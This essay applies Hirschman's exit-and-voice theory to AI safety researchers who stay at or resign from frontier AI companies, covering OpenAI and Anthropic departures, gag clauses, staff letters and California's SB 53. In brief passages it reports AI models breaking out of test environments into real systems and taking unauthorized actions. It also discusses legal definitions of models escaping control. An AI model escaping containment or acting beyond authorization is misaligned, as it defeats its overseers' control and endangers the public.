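| What to observe | Staff defend the agenda | Staff sincerely agree | The institute hired believers |
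|---|---|---|---|
| When their views became favorable | After they committed themselves, without a new result | After examining the evidence | Before they applied |
| Views after their exit options improve | More critical | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Views after the board makes the agenda final | More favorable | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Views on unrelated matters, such as pay, after leaving becomes harder | More forgiving | Unchanged | Unchanged |

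The last row follows from the Canadian studies, in which a forecast about emigration affected opinions about soup kitchens and women's salaries. A researcher who supports the agenda because of the method's results has no reason to judge her pay more leniently when a rival institute closes.

The change in exit options is the most useful of these tests, but it works best when the change has nothing to do with the science. If a rival institute starts hiring because its method has succeeded, that success is new evidence, and even a researcher who sincerely agreed with the old agenda should reconsider it. Suppose instead that a new immigration rule lets foreign researchers change employers without losing their visas. If they then become more critical of the agenda than colleagues at the same institute who were always free to move, their earlier support probably came partly from how hard it was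 to leave.

But silent skeptics would also speak up more once they could safely leave. To rule out this explanation, someone from outside the institute could ask staff to bet privately, before and after the new rule, on whether the next large test will succeed. Silent skeptics would bet against the method both times, while people who had been defending it would bet on it at first and become less confident after the rule changed.

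Even if nobody's bets changed, the staff could still be defending the agenda. A new visa rule improves a researcher's alternatives, but she has still spent years on her training. If that severe initiation is the main reason she defends the method, she may defend it as firmly as before. Testing this would require comparing people who trained for years with people like the programmer, who trained for weeks, and allowing for the first group's greater knowledge of the method.

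Departures can also make it look as if staff have come around to the agenda. If 20 of the institute's 40 staff support it and 10 of the skeptics leave, support rises from 50 to 67 percent although nobody has changed their mind. To detect real changes of mind, a study would have to follow the same people over several years, including those who leave. It would also have to begin before anyone knew whether the method worked, because people may later misremember how sure they were.

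## Staying to prevent worse, or resigning in protest

A researcher may also stay because the organization might do more harm without her. Suppose companies had begun to use the institute's method to decide which AI systems to release, and Ruth checked the results. If she resigned and the checks became careless, a dangerous system might reach the public, including her.

### Organizations that nobody can fully leave

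In chapter 7 of his 1970 book, Hirschman discussed organizations whose output affects people whether or not they belong, such as a state that may start a war. Public schools are a milder example. A shipper who switches from rail to trucks can ignore the railway, but parents who move their child to a private school still live among people who went to the public one, so they suffer too if it gets worse.

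Such a member may have good reason to stay even if she would be happier elsewhere. Hirschman set two conditions for this. Her leaving must make the organization's output worse, which rules out anyone the leaders could replace with an equal. She must also still care about that output after she leaves, because it affects her or people who matter to her.

When both conditions hold, decline can make a member less willing to leave. As the organization becomes more dangerous, having careful people inside it becomes more important.

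Suppose a faulty system could do 100 units of harm, and Ruth has a 3 percent chance of stopping it from inside the institute and a 1 percent chance from outside. Staying then prevents 2 more units of expected harm than leaving. If the possible harm rises to 1,000 and her chances don't change, staying prevents 20 more. But leaders on a bad course often listen less to their critics. If her chance from inside has fallen to 0.5 percent, leaving prevents 5 more units than staying. The reason for staying therefore grows stronger only if she keeps her influence as the danger increases.

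Hirschman warned that when people say they stayed to prevent something worse, they are usually justifying opportunism after the fact. The argument suits anyone who wants to keep a good job, and it is hard to refute because, however badly things go, they can say it would have been worse without them. He still thought the argument was sometimes right. When a powerful state could cause a catastrophe, he saw some value in officials spineless enough to remain in their posts until the crisis came, provided they then spoke up.

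The argument also implies that someone who still cares about the organization's output gains little by leaving quietly, so her real alternative to staying is to resign in protest and oppose the policy from outside.

### Officials who doubted the Vietnam War

In chapter 8, Hirschman applied this to American officials who privately opposed the escalation in Vietnam. He drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), by a historian who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966.

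Thomson described what he called the "domestication of dissenters". When Undersecretary of State George Ball began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak at intervals as the war escalated. Thomson assumed Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted he had enjoyed it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove".

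Hirschman thought the role of official dissenter took away a dissenter's strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. Colleagues who know what he will say at every meeting, and that he will be back for the next one, no longer have to worry that he might leave. City Ethics, which summarizes Hirschman's argument for people in local government, adds that an official dissenter also agrees to keep the dispute secret. Thomson allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner, though nobody can check that.

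Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. An official who wants to keep his influence gives way on today's issue so that leaders will listen to him on a later one. When the later issue arrives, the same reasoning applies. Even senior men with secure reputations kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power. Resigning was also harder for them than for a British minister, who keeps a seat in parliament and can keep arguing there.

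The doubters helped defend the policy they doubted. Their superiors considered them the best people to calm the war's critics, and one of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his time on public relations, answering letters and meeting delegations of angry Quakers and professors. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. A safety researcher whose company sends her to reassure worried outsiders could end up in the same position, since her working there may make them trust the company more.

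Thomson's account partly supports the officials who stayed. As the experts became more pessimistic, the government replaced them with "can-do guys", energetic people who knew less about Vietnam. Doubters therefore had reason to fear that their successors would be worse.

When the doubters left, they generally left quietly. Ball left in the fall of 1966 without a public break. Thomson returned to Harvard that year and published his criticism two years later. He wrote as a participant who had his own silence to explain, and he couldn't compare this government with one whose doubters had resigned publicly. Hirschman believed that public resignations would have had more effect, but he had almost none over Vietnam to examine.

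### The less careful replacement

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He was a pretraining researcher, working on the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of text, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he describes Anthropic's staff as well aware of the risks but "locked in a race to get there first". He wrote that they believe no rival would act as responsibly.

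Hirschman's argument appears here at two levels. The company stays in the race because a less careful company would otherwise win, and the researcher stays at the company because a less careful person would otherwise have her job. The first claim can be true without the second, since Anthropic might be the safest company to lead the field and still do just as well without her.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also said that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, wrote that developers continue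 partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

The best case for staying starts from the assumption that the company will build the system anyway. If a worried safety researcher leaves, her successor may be nearly as skilled but much less likely to report a failed test or object to a launch. One such departure changes little, but after fifty the company may disclose fewer accidents and have nobody senior left to argue for a pause. People who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI also hope to develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy and to try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory.

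The argument is most convincing for someone whose job is to shape how a model behaves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving a large funder of AI safety work to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the written principles behind it. If Claude behaves better because of a passage he argued for, he can cite that passage as evidence of his influence.

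Coxon, by contrast, worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and it isn't clear that a worried researcher does this more safely than an unworried one. Hirschman's first condition therefore seems to fail for Coxon, although it may hold for Hubinger. Both men could be right even if they shared the same fears and made opposite choices.

Coxon's own reasons for leaving were broader. He thought the safety work was real but too weak to withstand the pressure on it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He asked other researchers whether they should keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. If thousands of people each stay because they think the work will continue without them, their combined labor keeps it going.

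Both arguments depend on how easily the company can replace the researcher. If her successor would be just as good and as careful, staying prevents nothing, but leaving won't slow the company either, so any benefit from leaving has to come from what she says when she resigns. If nobody could do her work as well, leaving would slow whatever she works on. That could be a reason for a pretraining researcher to leave, but it is a reason for someone who tests models for dangerous abilities to stay. The argument that "someone worse would do it" assumes a successor who is as skilled as she is but less careful.

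Some AI safety researchers advise safety staff to stay at a company that has very few of them, because each one matters more there than at Anthropic, which has many. This leads to Hirschman's odd result that people who care about safety have the most reason to stay at the company that cares least about it. Critics reply that a handful of worried employees at a company in a hurry would have little money or influence. They also point out that staying should be compared with what a researcher could do by putting the same effort into opposing the company from outside.

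Outsiders may see staying as worse than leaving. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Coxon's former colleagues more shocking than his resignation. But if Hubinger had kept his estimate to himself, he would have been just as involved in the work, and the public would have known less.

### What would count as influence

A researcher who stays to prevent worse is predicting that her presence will change some decisions. She can test this by writing down what leaders plan to do, what she says against it and what they end up doing.

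Suppose that after a year Ruth has objected ten times and her director has given way on seven. If all seven concerned the wording of reports, and the three refusals concerned whether to approve an AI system, her position is closer to Ball's than she thinks. One delayed approval would be better evidence of influence than all seven changes of wording, particularly if the director had already announced his decision and cited her objection when he reversed it. Invitations to meetings and praise for her candor show only that she has access, which Ball also had in plenty.

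Ruth would also have to consider whether someone else would have made the same objection. If the institute's lawyer raised it the day before, the delay isn't evidence that she should stay.

A record like this can miss influence that matters only once. Hirschman's spineless official is valuable for a single decision in a crisis, and ten quiet years are little evidence of how he would act then. But voice takes practice, so an official who has given way on every small matter is unlikely to object in a crisis.

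It helps if researchers decide in advance what would make them resign, because resigning is usually hard to undo, while someone who stays can still leave next month. Waiting therefore looks like the safer choice on any given day. A researcher could write down what would make her leave, such as her institute approving a system that had failed its test, and give the note to a friend who works elsewhere. If the institute then approved such a system and she stayed, the friend could ask whether, a year earlier, she would have accepted her reasons for staying.

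Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, now thinks he should have left sooner. He told the reporter Sharon Goldman that he didn't regret joining, because he had learned a lot and probably made a positive difference. But he had considered leaving before the company's board crisis of November 2023, and said, "in retrospect, I should have just done it". He warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. If he is right, staying may distort a researcher's estimate of her own influence.

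### The 2024 resignations from OpenAI

Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo believed that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He didn't think the company was ready to handle it. After the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and quickly rehired him, three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, which convinced Kokotajlo to leave. He later founded a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI.

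Jan Leike resigned the month after Kokotajlo. He had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, whose task was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and by the end of May he had joined Anthropic.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left, though some members continued similar work on other teams. In May it created a committee to advise on safety and security decisions, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. These changes followed the resignations, but OpenAI may have made them for other reasons. The company said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

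Kokotajlo estimated that the company had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he told Goldman, describing people who gave up one at a time. If those who left had threatened to leave together, they might have had some bargaining power. Because they left separately over several months, management had time to adjust, and their remaining colleagues had fewer allies after each departure.

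Kokotajlo continued to use his voice from outside. In August he and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, saying the company's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. The governor vetoed the bill the next month.

### Paying to speak after leaving

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed.

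Suppose a researcher has $1 million in vested equity and would earn another $300,000 by staying one more year. Under ordinary terms, leaving costs her the $300,000 whether or not she speaks out afterwards. Under OpenAI's terms, leaving quietly would also cost her $300,000, but keeping the right to criticize the company might cost her $1.3 million. The possible loss of her vested equity gives her a strong reason to leave quietly, as Thomson and Ball did, but no further reason to stay. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she was content or because she had signed it.

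Kokotajlo refused to sign. He later said his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, and that he had been prepared to lose it all. After Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the provision, told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promises not to criticize it unless the promise was mutual.

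This is the clearest change at a company traceable to one of these resignations. It made later protests easier, but it concerned the terms of leaving and did not directly affect how OpenAI developed AI.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them. In the safety policy it published that October, it promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Since January 2026, California law has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law protects reports to officials and managers, so it would be little help to a pretraining researcher who wanted to raise concerns on X.

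Employment contracts are private, and outsiders usually learn their terms only when someone leaks or defies them, so the behavior of former employees is useful evidence. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI when he accused the company by name of gambling with people's lives, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He evidently didn't expect to lose the equity, which fits OpenAI's promise.

Axios also reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would vest. Losing unvested equity is an ordinary cost of leaving, but it made him more believable, because he could have posted the same warning two months later and kept the equity.

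### The 2026 resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions. According to Gizmodo, he wanted work that would let him act on his principles. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that he planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

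Sharma didn't name a decision he opposed, so Anthropic had nothing specific to answer. The company told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he had not been its head of safety. The Next Web reported that in the same month, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its main safety policy that had bound it regardless of what its rivals did. There is no sign that his letter changed what the company did.

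Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that week after two years as a researcher, explaining in *The New York Times* that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses and marriages because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what they had said. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected financial pressure to weaken those rules. She was an economist and already held a fellowship at Harvard, so she had a better exit option than Ruth.

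OpenAI was already introducing the ads when she resigned, and her essay is not known to have changed its plans. But she made a claim that others can check, which Sharma did not. If ads begin to influence ChatGPT's answers, readers will know she was right.

Coxon was more specific than Sharma but less specific than Hitzig. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race eventually skips steps in overseeing its systems. So he was not exposing any wrongdoing, although Axios called him a whistleblower. An outsider could have made much the same argument about competition, but Coxon also reported what people inside the companies believe, and Hubinger and Marks then confirmed his report.

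He said he was leaving the industry, and he spent the following days giving interviews. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views, but criticized it for leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why the post had spread so much further than earlier warnings with nearly the same message.

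Its effects on policy are harder to see. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*), but he had been calling for AI regulation before Coxon resigned. Both companies had also paused some of their testing before the resignation, after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems that summer. Anthropic had issued no response to Coxon's resignation by the next day, and no change at either company is known to have resulted from it.

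These resignations are a poor sample for judging whether protest works. They all involve companies with large investors and strong competitors, and the sample excludes cases where staff privately threatened to resign and got what they wanted.

### How many departures were protests

Former staff and other people close to the companies disagree about how often safety researchers have resigned in protest. In one online discussion, a participant thought that only one or two had left a leading company over poor safety policies. Another counted about six who had criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced their departure. Both counts could be right, because people who criticize a company as they leave may have left for other reasons.

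A former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant factor in his decision to leave, but bad safety policies were not. He said that if he had been leaving over OpenAI's weak security, he would first have tried to find out what measures the company had and raised specific objections internally.

News reports often blur these differences. Goldman's list of safety departures from OpenAI includes the co-founder John Schulman, who moved to Anthropic and said publicly that he was not leaving for lack of support for safety research. In February 2026, Tech Brew and CNN covered Sharma and Hitzig alongside two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, who had posted friendly farewells without complaining about safety. Musk suggested that he had pushed the two out.

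Leike, Kokotajlo, Hitzig and Coxon all left and publicly opposed their company's course, so they resigned in protest in the sense used here, whatever their motives. Sharma is a borderline case because he criticized the pressures at Anthropic but didn't say what it should do differently. The former employee's test, whether someone objected internally first, is a better guide to motive when the complaint is about something the company controls, such as its security. It works less well for Coxon, whose main complaint was about a race that Anthropic could not have ended alone, even if he had persuaded it to try.

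## Dissent by frontier AI staff who could easily leave

Ruth has one dull offer outside her institute. A well-known researcher at a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable models, can often choose among several rivals. Hirschman's claims about exit options lead to opposite predictions about such a researcher. If a good alternative makes arguing less worthwhile, she will leave at the first serious disagreement. The airline study by Gans and colleagues fits this prediction, since passengers complained less where no airline dominated. But if employers listen to people they are afraid of losing, she will argue more than Ruth does and win more often.

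A staff member who could easily leave may also get what she wants without resigning or complaining. In the bargaining models, leaders who know what a member could get elsewhere offer her enough to stay before she complains, so outsiders see neither.

### Movement between companies in 2026

Frontier AI researchers do leave their employers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes Google losing two prominent researchers to rivals in a single month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder within a year to leave the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence group, and several soon left, some for OpenAI.

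These are famous people whose moves make the news, so the list can't show how often ordinary researchers leave. It also contains little evidence of dissent. Weng said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Many critics of the companies fear this work most. Other researchers move for money, equity in a company that may soon go public, computing power, or the freedom to pursue their own technical approach.

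A researcher's wish for technical freedom can reflect disagreement with the research agenda. If she thinks her company has chosen the wrong method, she can take her own to a rival that will fund it, without first having to persuade her employer. The company she leaves keeps its agenda, with one fewer critic on staff.

Employers fear losing researchers who could easily leave, and they offer very high pay, prestigious titles and large amounts of computing power to keep them. But a company can give a researcher all of these without changing its research agenda. A researcher who gets more computing power for her own project gains influence over that project and perhaps none over the company's main research direction. Some employers may have changed a research plan to keep someone, but they would have little reason to announce it.

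Public listings may help show whether staff argue more when they can afford to leave. Leaving costs a researcher more when she has equity she can't yet keep or sell, and that cost falls once she can sell her shares. After companies go public, they should see more quiet departures if easy exit weakens voice, or more arguments if it strengthens voice.

Some researchers worry that their bargaining power will fade as AI systems take over more of the work of developing new models. If they are right, a threat to leave would be more effective now than later, so researchers who want to change their company's course have a reason to make it soon. The same worry may also persuade them to take the best-paid job while they can.

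### When every company has the same defect

Hirschman considered competing firms that all sell a product with the same fault, which buyers discover only by using it. Unhappy customers switch between the firms, so each firm gains about as many customers as it loses. Its sales hold steady, and its managers see no reason to act. Meanwhile, the customers spend their energy looking for a better brand that doesn't exist. Hirschman concluded that a monopoly might serve them better, because they would know they had nowhere else to go and would complain.

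Suppose two AI companies employ 1,000 researchers each. Every year, 50 people at each company decide that their employer is developing AI recklessly fast, and they move to the other one. A hundred people protest by leaving each year, yet both companies still have 1,000 researchers.

The race between AI companies is a plausible example of a shared fault. Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before he resigned. Nolan reported that he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well. But he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He complained publicly only after working at both, like the customers Hirschman described who complain only after trying a second brand.

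Researchers who resign are not entirely like customers who switch brands, because a research director knows who resigned and can ask her why, while a manufacturer rarely knows why a customer stopped buying. A researcher can also take a safety technique to her new employer or argue for a change there, while a customer brings only money. Not all moves between employers cancel out, either. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic after criticizing OpenAI's attitude to safety, and if many safety researchers make the same move while few move back, OpenAI has a signal, whether or not it acts on it.

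A balanced exchange of staff between companies hides a protest only if the people moving are leaving in protest. Most of the motives in the Axios article concern differences between companies, such as pay and computing power, and for those motives exit is a fairly accurate signal. Testing Hirschman's idea properly would require knowing where each person went and why, including people whose moves never make the news.

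### The founding of Anthropic

Researchers with enough of a reputation to attract investors can also leave to start their own company. Huamani (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, and it has since presented itself as more responsible than the other leading AI companies. Their departure did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT the following year, and any influence they had on OpenAI had to come from what they did after leaving.

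In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, and that California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require such frameworks. If this account is right, the founders influenced a company where they didn't work, which they could hardly have done by writing memos at OpenAI. But Anthropic is judging its own influence, and the British government was also asking AI companies for safety policies in the fall of 2023, so some of the frameworks might have appeared anyway.

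The founders of Anthropic also added a competitor to the race. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing hard, preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to stay ahead of Chinese companies. Anthropic said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict, but in February it had dropped its promise to keep one safety commitment whatever its rivals did. If Coxon is right, Anthropic came to share the fault that led its founders to leave OpenAI.

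Anthropic's founders could answer that a less careful company would otherwise be in its place. This applies to a whole company the argument that a researcher who quits would be replaced by someone less careful, and it depends just as heavily on what others would have done. The founders' exit also deprived OpenAI's remaining safety staff of senior allies. When those staff gave up one by one in 2024, people who might have backed them were running a rival, though nobody can know whether they would have won together.

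### The July 2026 statement

A company that fears its rivals may be unable to slow down alone, even if its staff persuade it that it should. Staff who see the race as the problem therefore have reason to appeal to someone with power over all the companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies did this on July 28, 2026, in an open letter to the US government. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), listed 1,171 names later that month, and the number had passed 1,300 by September.

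The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. They wanted it to be possible to slow down if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so immediately.

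The letter is weak evidence that staff disagree with their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, and its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. Most of the NIH staff who signed the Bethesda Declaration hid their names from their director, whereas Anthropic employees risked nothing by signing alongside their chief executive and might even have found it awkward to refuse. The number of signers therefore doesn't show how many would have signed a letter their employers opposed.

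Seventy-six signers added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no company was willing to leave on its own. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might fall behind development. John Schulman, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, came closer to making a demand of employers, though in that role he was partly addressing himself. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

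Schulman also said he signed to help establish common knowledge, meaning that people would know that others were worried and that those others knew this too. A researcher who thinks staff at rival companies are unworried has less reason to urge restraint on her own company. Seeing their signatures could change her mind, even if her chief executive also signed.

There is little evidence that the letter changed what companies did. Nolan links the growing concern among staff to the decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training. But the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions, and they might have paused without the letter.

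### Letters against an employer's decision

In 2018, Google staff challenged their own management over Project Maven. They learned in March that the company was helping the US Department of Defense with AI for analyzing drone footage, and in April about 3,000 of them signed an open letter against it. Google said in June that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles, and in October it withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract, as Belfield (2020) recounts in *Activism by the AI Community*.

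Google's leaders had not signed the Maven letter and could have refused its request, so the protest is much better evidence of voice than the 2026 statement. But the letter had far more signers than most companies have AI researchers, and many of the signers worked on things other than AI. The protest also concerned a single contract that Google could easily afford to lose.

Staff at several technology companies also wrote letters that year against work for US immigration agencies, with less clear success. In November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, which helped end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to settle such disputes in private arbitration. By then, another letter was circulating against Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Two employees who emailed it to colleagues complained that fighting one project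 at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

The victory over Maven did not last. In February 2025, Google revised its principles to remove the promise not to develop AI for weapons. Unlike people who leave over a decision, staff who stay and win may have to win again under different managers.

OpenAI employees who signed a letter in June 2024 wanted protection for speaking out about serious risks. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed, credited the company for changing its non-disparagement terms. But he warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. A good offer elsewhere makes being fired less frightening but doesn't pay damages, so fear of a lawsuit could silence even a researcher whom several companies would gladly hire.

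These letters concerned who would use the technology, how the company treated its staff and what employees could safely disclose. None claimed that a company's main research method would fail. A researcher with a technical objection would more naturally raise it in a meeting or a paper, so open letters are weak evidence of how often frontier staff dispute the research agenda.

### Hubinger's and Marks's public statements

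Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of Coxon's warning in September 2026 while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said researchers could only "nudge" AI systems toward better behavior and had no reliable way to align them. A third safety researcher there, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

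Nolan described employees as breaking ranks. But *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei soon said he mostly agreed with Coxon, while setting out how Anthropic would continue its work. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within a week other heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. If Marks is right about senior staff, he was describing what Anthropic's leaders believed rather than opposing it.

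Hubinger and Marks could not be sure how Amodei would respond when they wrote their posts. But they knew he had signed the July statement, which warned that AI could outpace human control, so they had good reason to think he would tolerate a blunter version of the same warning.

The quoted posts also make no demand of Anthropic. Newport, a computer scientist who was appalled by them, proposed that the companies stop developing agents that have hacking tools and run for days without supervision. He thought stopping would cost them almost no revenue. If an Anthropic employee had publicly demanded this and Amodei had publicly refused, her post would be far better evidence that people with good exit options use voice.

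The work Hubinger described as off track in his post is partly his own. Ruth, who has invested six years in her method and has nowhere else to go, might be tempted to find reasons why it was doing well. Hubinger probably has excellent alternatives and could admit a problem without ending his career, though one post can't establish that this is why he admitted it. His admission also harms his agenda less than Ruth's would harm hers, because an unsolved problem is a reason to give alignment research more money, whereas a method that will never work is a reason to close the project.

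### Scarce talent as bargaining power

Belfield attributed successes such as the Maven protest partly to bargaining power, which he defined as the ability to make the other side suffer if there is no agreement while avoiding losses oneself. Companies could not easily replace skilled AI researchers. Even specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign that demand exceeded supply. Companies like Google also depend on ordinary consumers, so bad publicity hurts them more than it would hurt a contractor with a few large clients.

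AI staff seemed willing to use their power to leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers in general. But few AI staff belonged to unions, and many had signed confidentiality agreements that limited what they could say even after leaving.

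Belfield expected universities to train many more AI researchers, which would weaken the bargaining power of those already in the field unless demand grew just as fast. For the best-known researchers, demand has clearly kept up. He also wondered whether companies would shift from research to routine applications and need less skilled staff. He didn't discuss the possibility that AI systems could do the research themselves, a threat that now worries some researchers.

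A scarce researcher can influence her own terms of employment more easily than her company's course. A company that would rather lose her than slow down can try to hire an equally scarce researcher from a rival, perhaps one who is leaving for the same reason. It can't do this if most of the people who could replace her also refuse. Belfield recognized that his argument depended on such unity, and he doubted that a larger profession would be as close-knit as one whose members had all attended the same small conferences. More than a thousand people at rival companies agreed on the 2026 statement, but their managers also accepted it.

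Belfield begins his article with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the best thing AI researchers can do is "vote with their feet". Hassabis meant this as a description of their power, but the advice also suits managers, because researchers who leave no longer raise objections inside the organization.

In an appendix to the article, Belfield suggests treating employees as veto players, meaning people whose consent is needed for any change to the status quo. This idea may explain more than scarcity does. In 2018, work on military AI was still new to Google, so staff could block it by refusing to take part. But companies are already racing to build more capable AI, so staff who want to slow them down need a change, which management can block, as can rivals that refuse to slow down too. This difference would help explain why employees could stop a contract but turned to the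 government about the race.

### What California law protects

Belfield wrote before any state had a law specifically to protect AI staff who report dangers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, offers two levels of protection, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee of a frontier developer can report a suspected violation of the law, such as a failure to disclose a serious accident or a misleading statement about the company's safety framework. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such accidents can also report a danger that breaks no law.

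The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack under human direction would not count, however large. It also says that employees may keep quiet because nobody can easily calculate whether a new kind of risk would pass the threshold.

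The statute also limits whom these safety staff can tell (text reproduced in Counsel Stack, 2025). They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law does not explicitly protect warnings to the press or the public, so if Anthropic had wanted to punish Hubinger for his post, he would have had to rely mainly on his ability to find another job.

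The protection is stronger in court. An employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Judges can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and to pay her legal fees if she wins. The state can fine a company at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 11 minutes. Contractors, who do much of the testing for dangerous abilities, have no protection under SB 53 because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

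A dispute about a research agenda mostly falls outside this law. Suppose Ruth worked for a frontier company and believed its method for predicting neural networks would never work. Spending money on a doomed method is neither illegal nor catastrophic. If the company used the method to declare a model safe, she might be able to report a specific danger or misleading claims by the company about its safety framework. She could be protected even if she turned out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported.

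But according to the Assembly's analysis, the ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This could well protect a director who sincerely blames the failed tests on engineering. The law can therefore do much less about leaders who are honestly mistaken about a method than about those who hide what they know.

### What company policies cover

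SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell its officers and directors about such reports every quarter.

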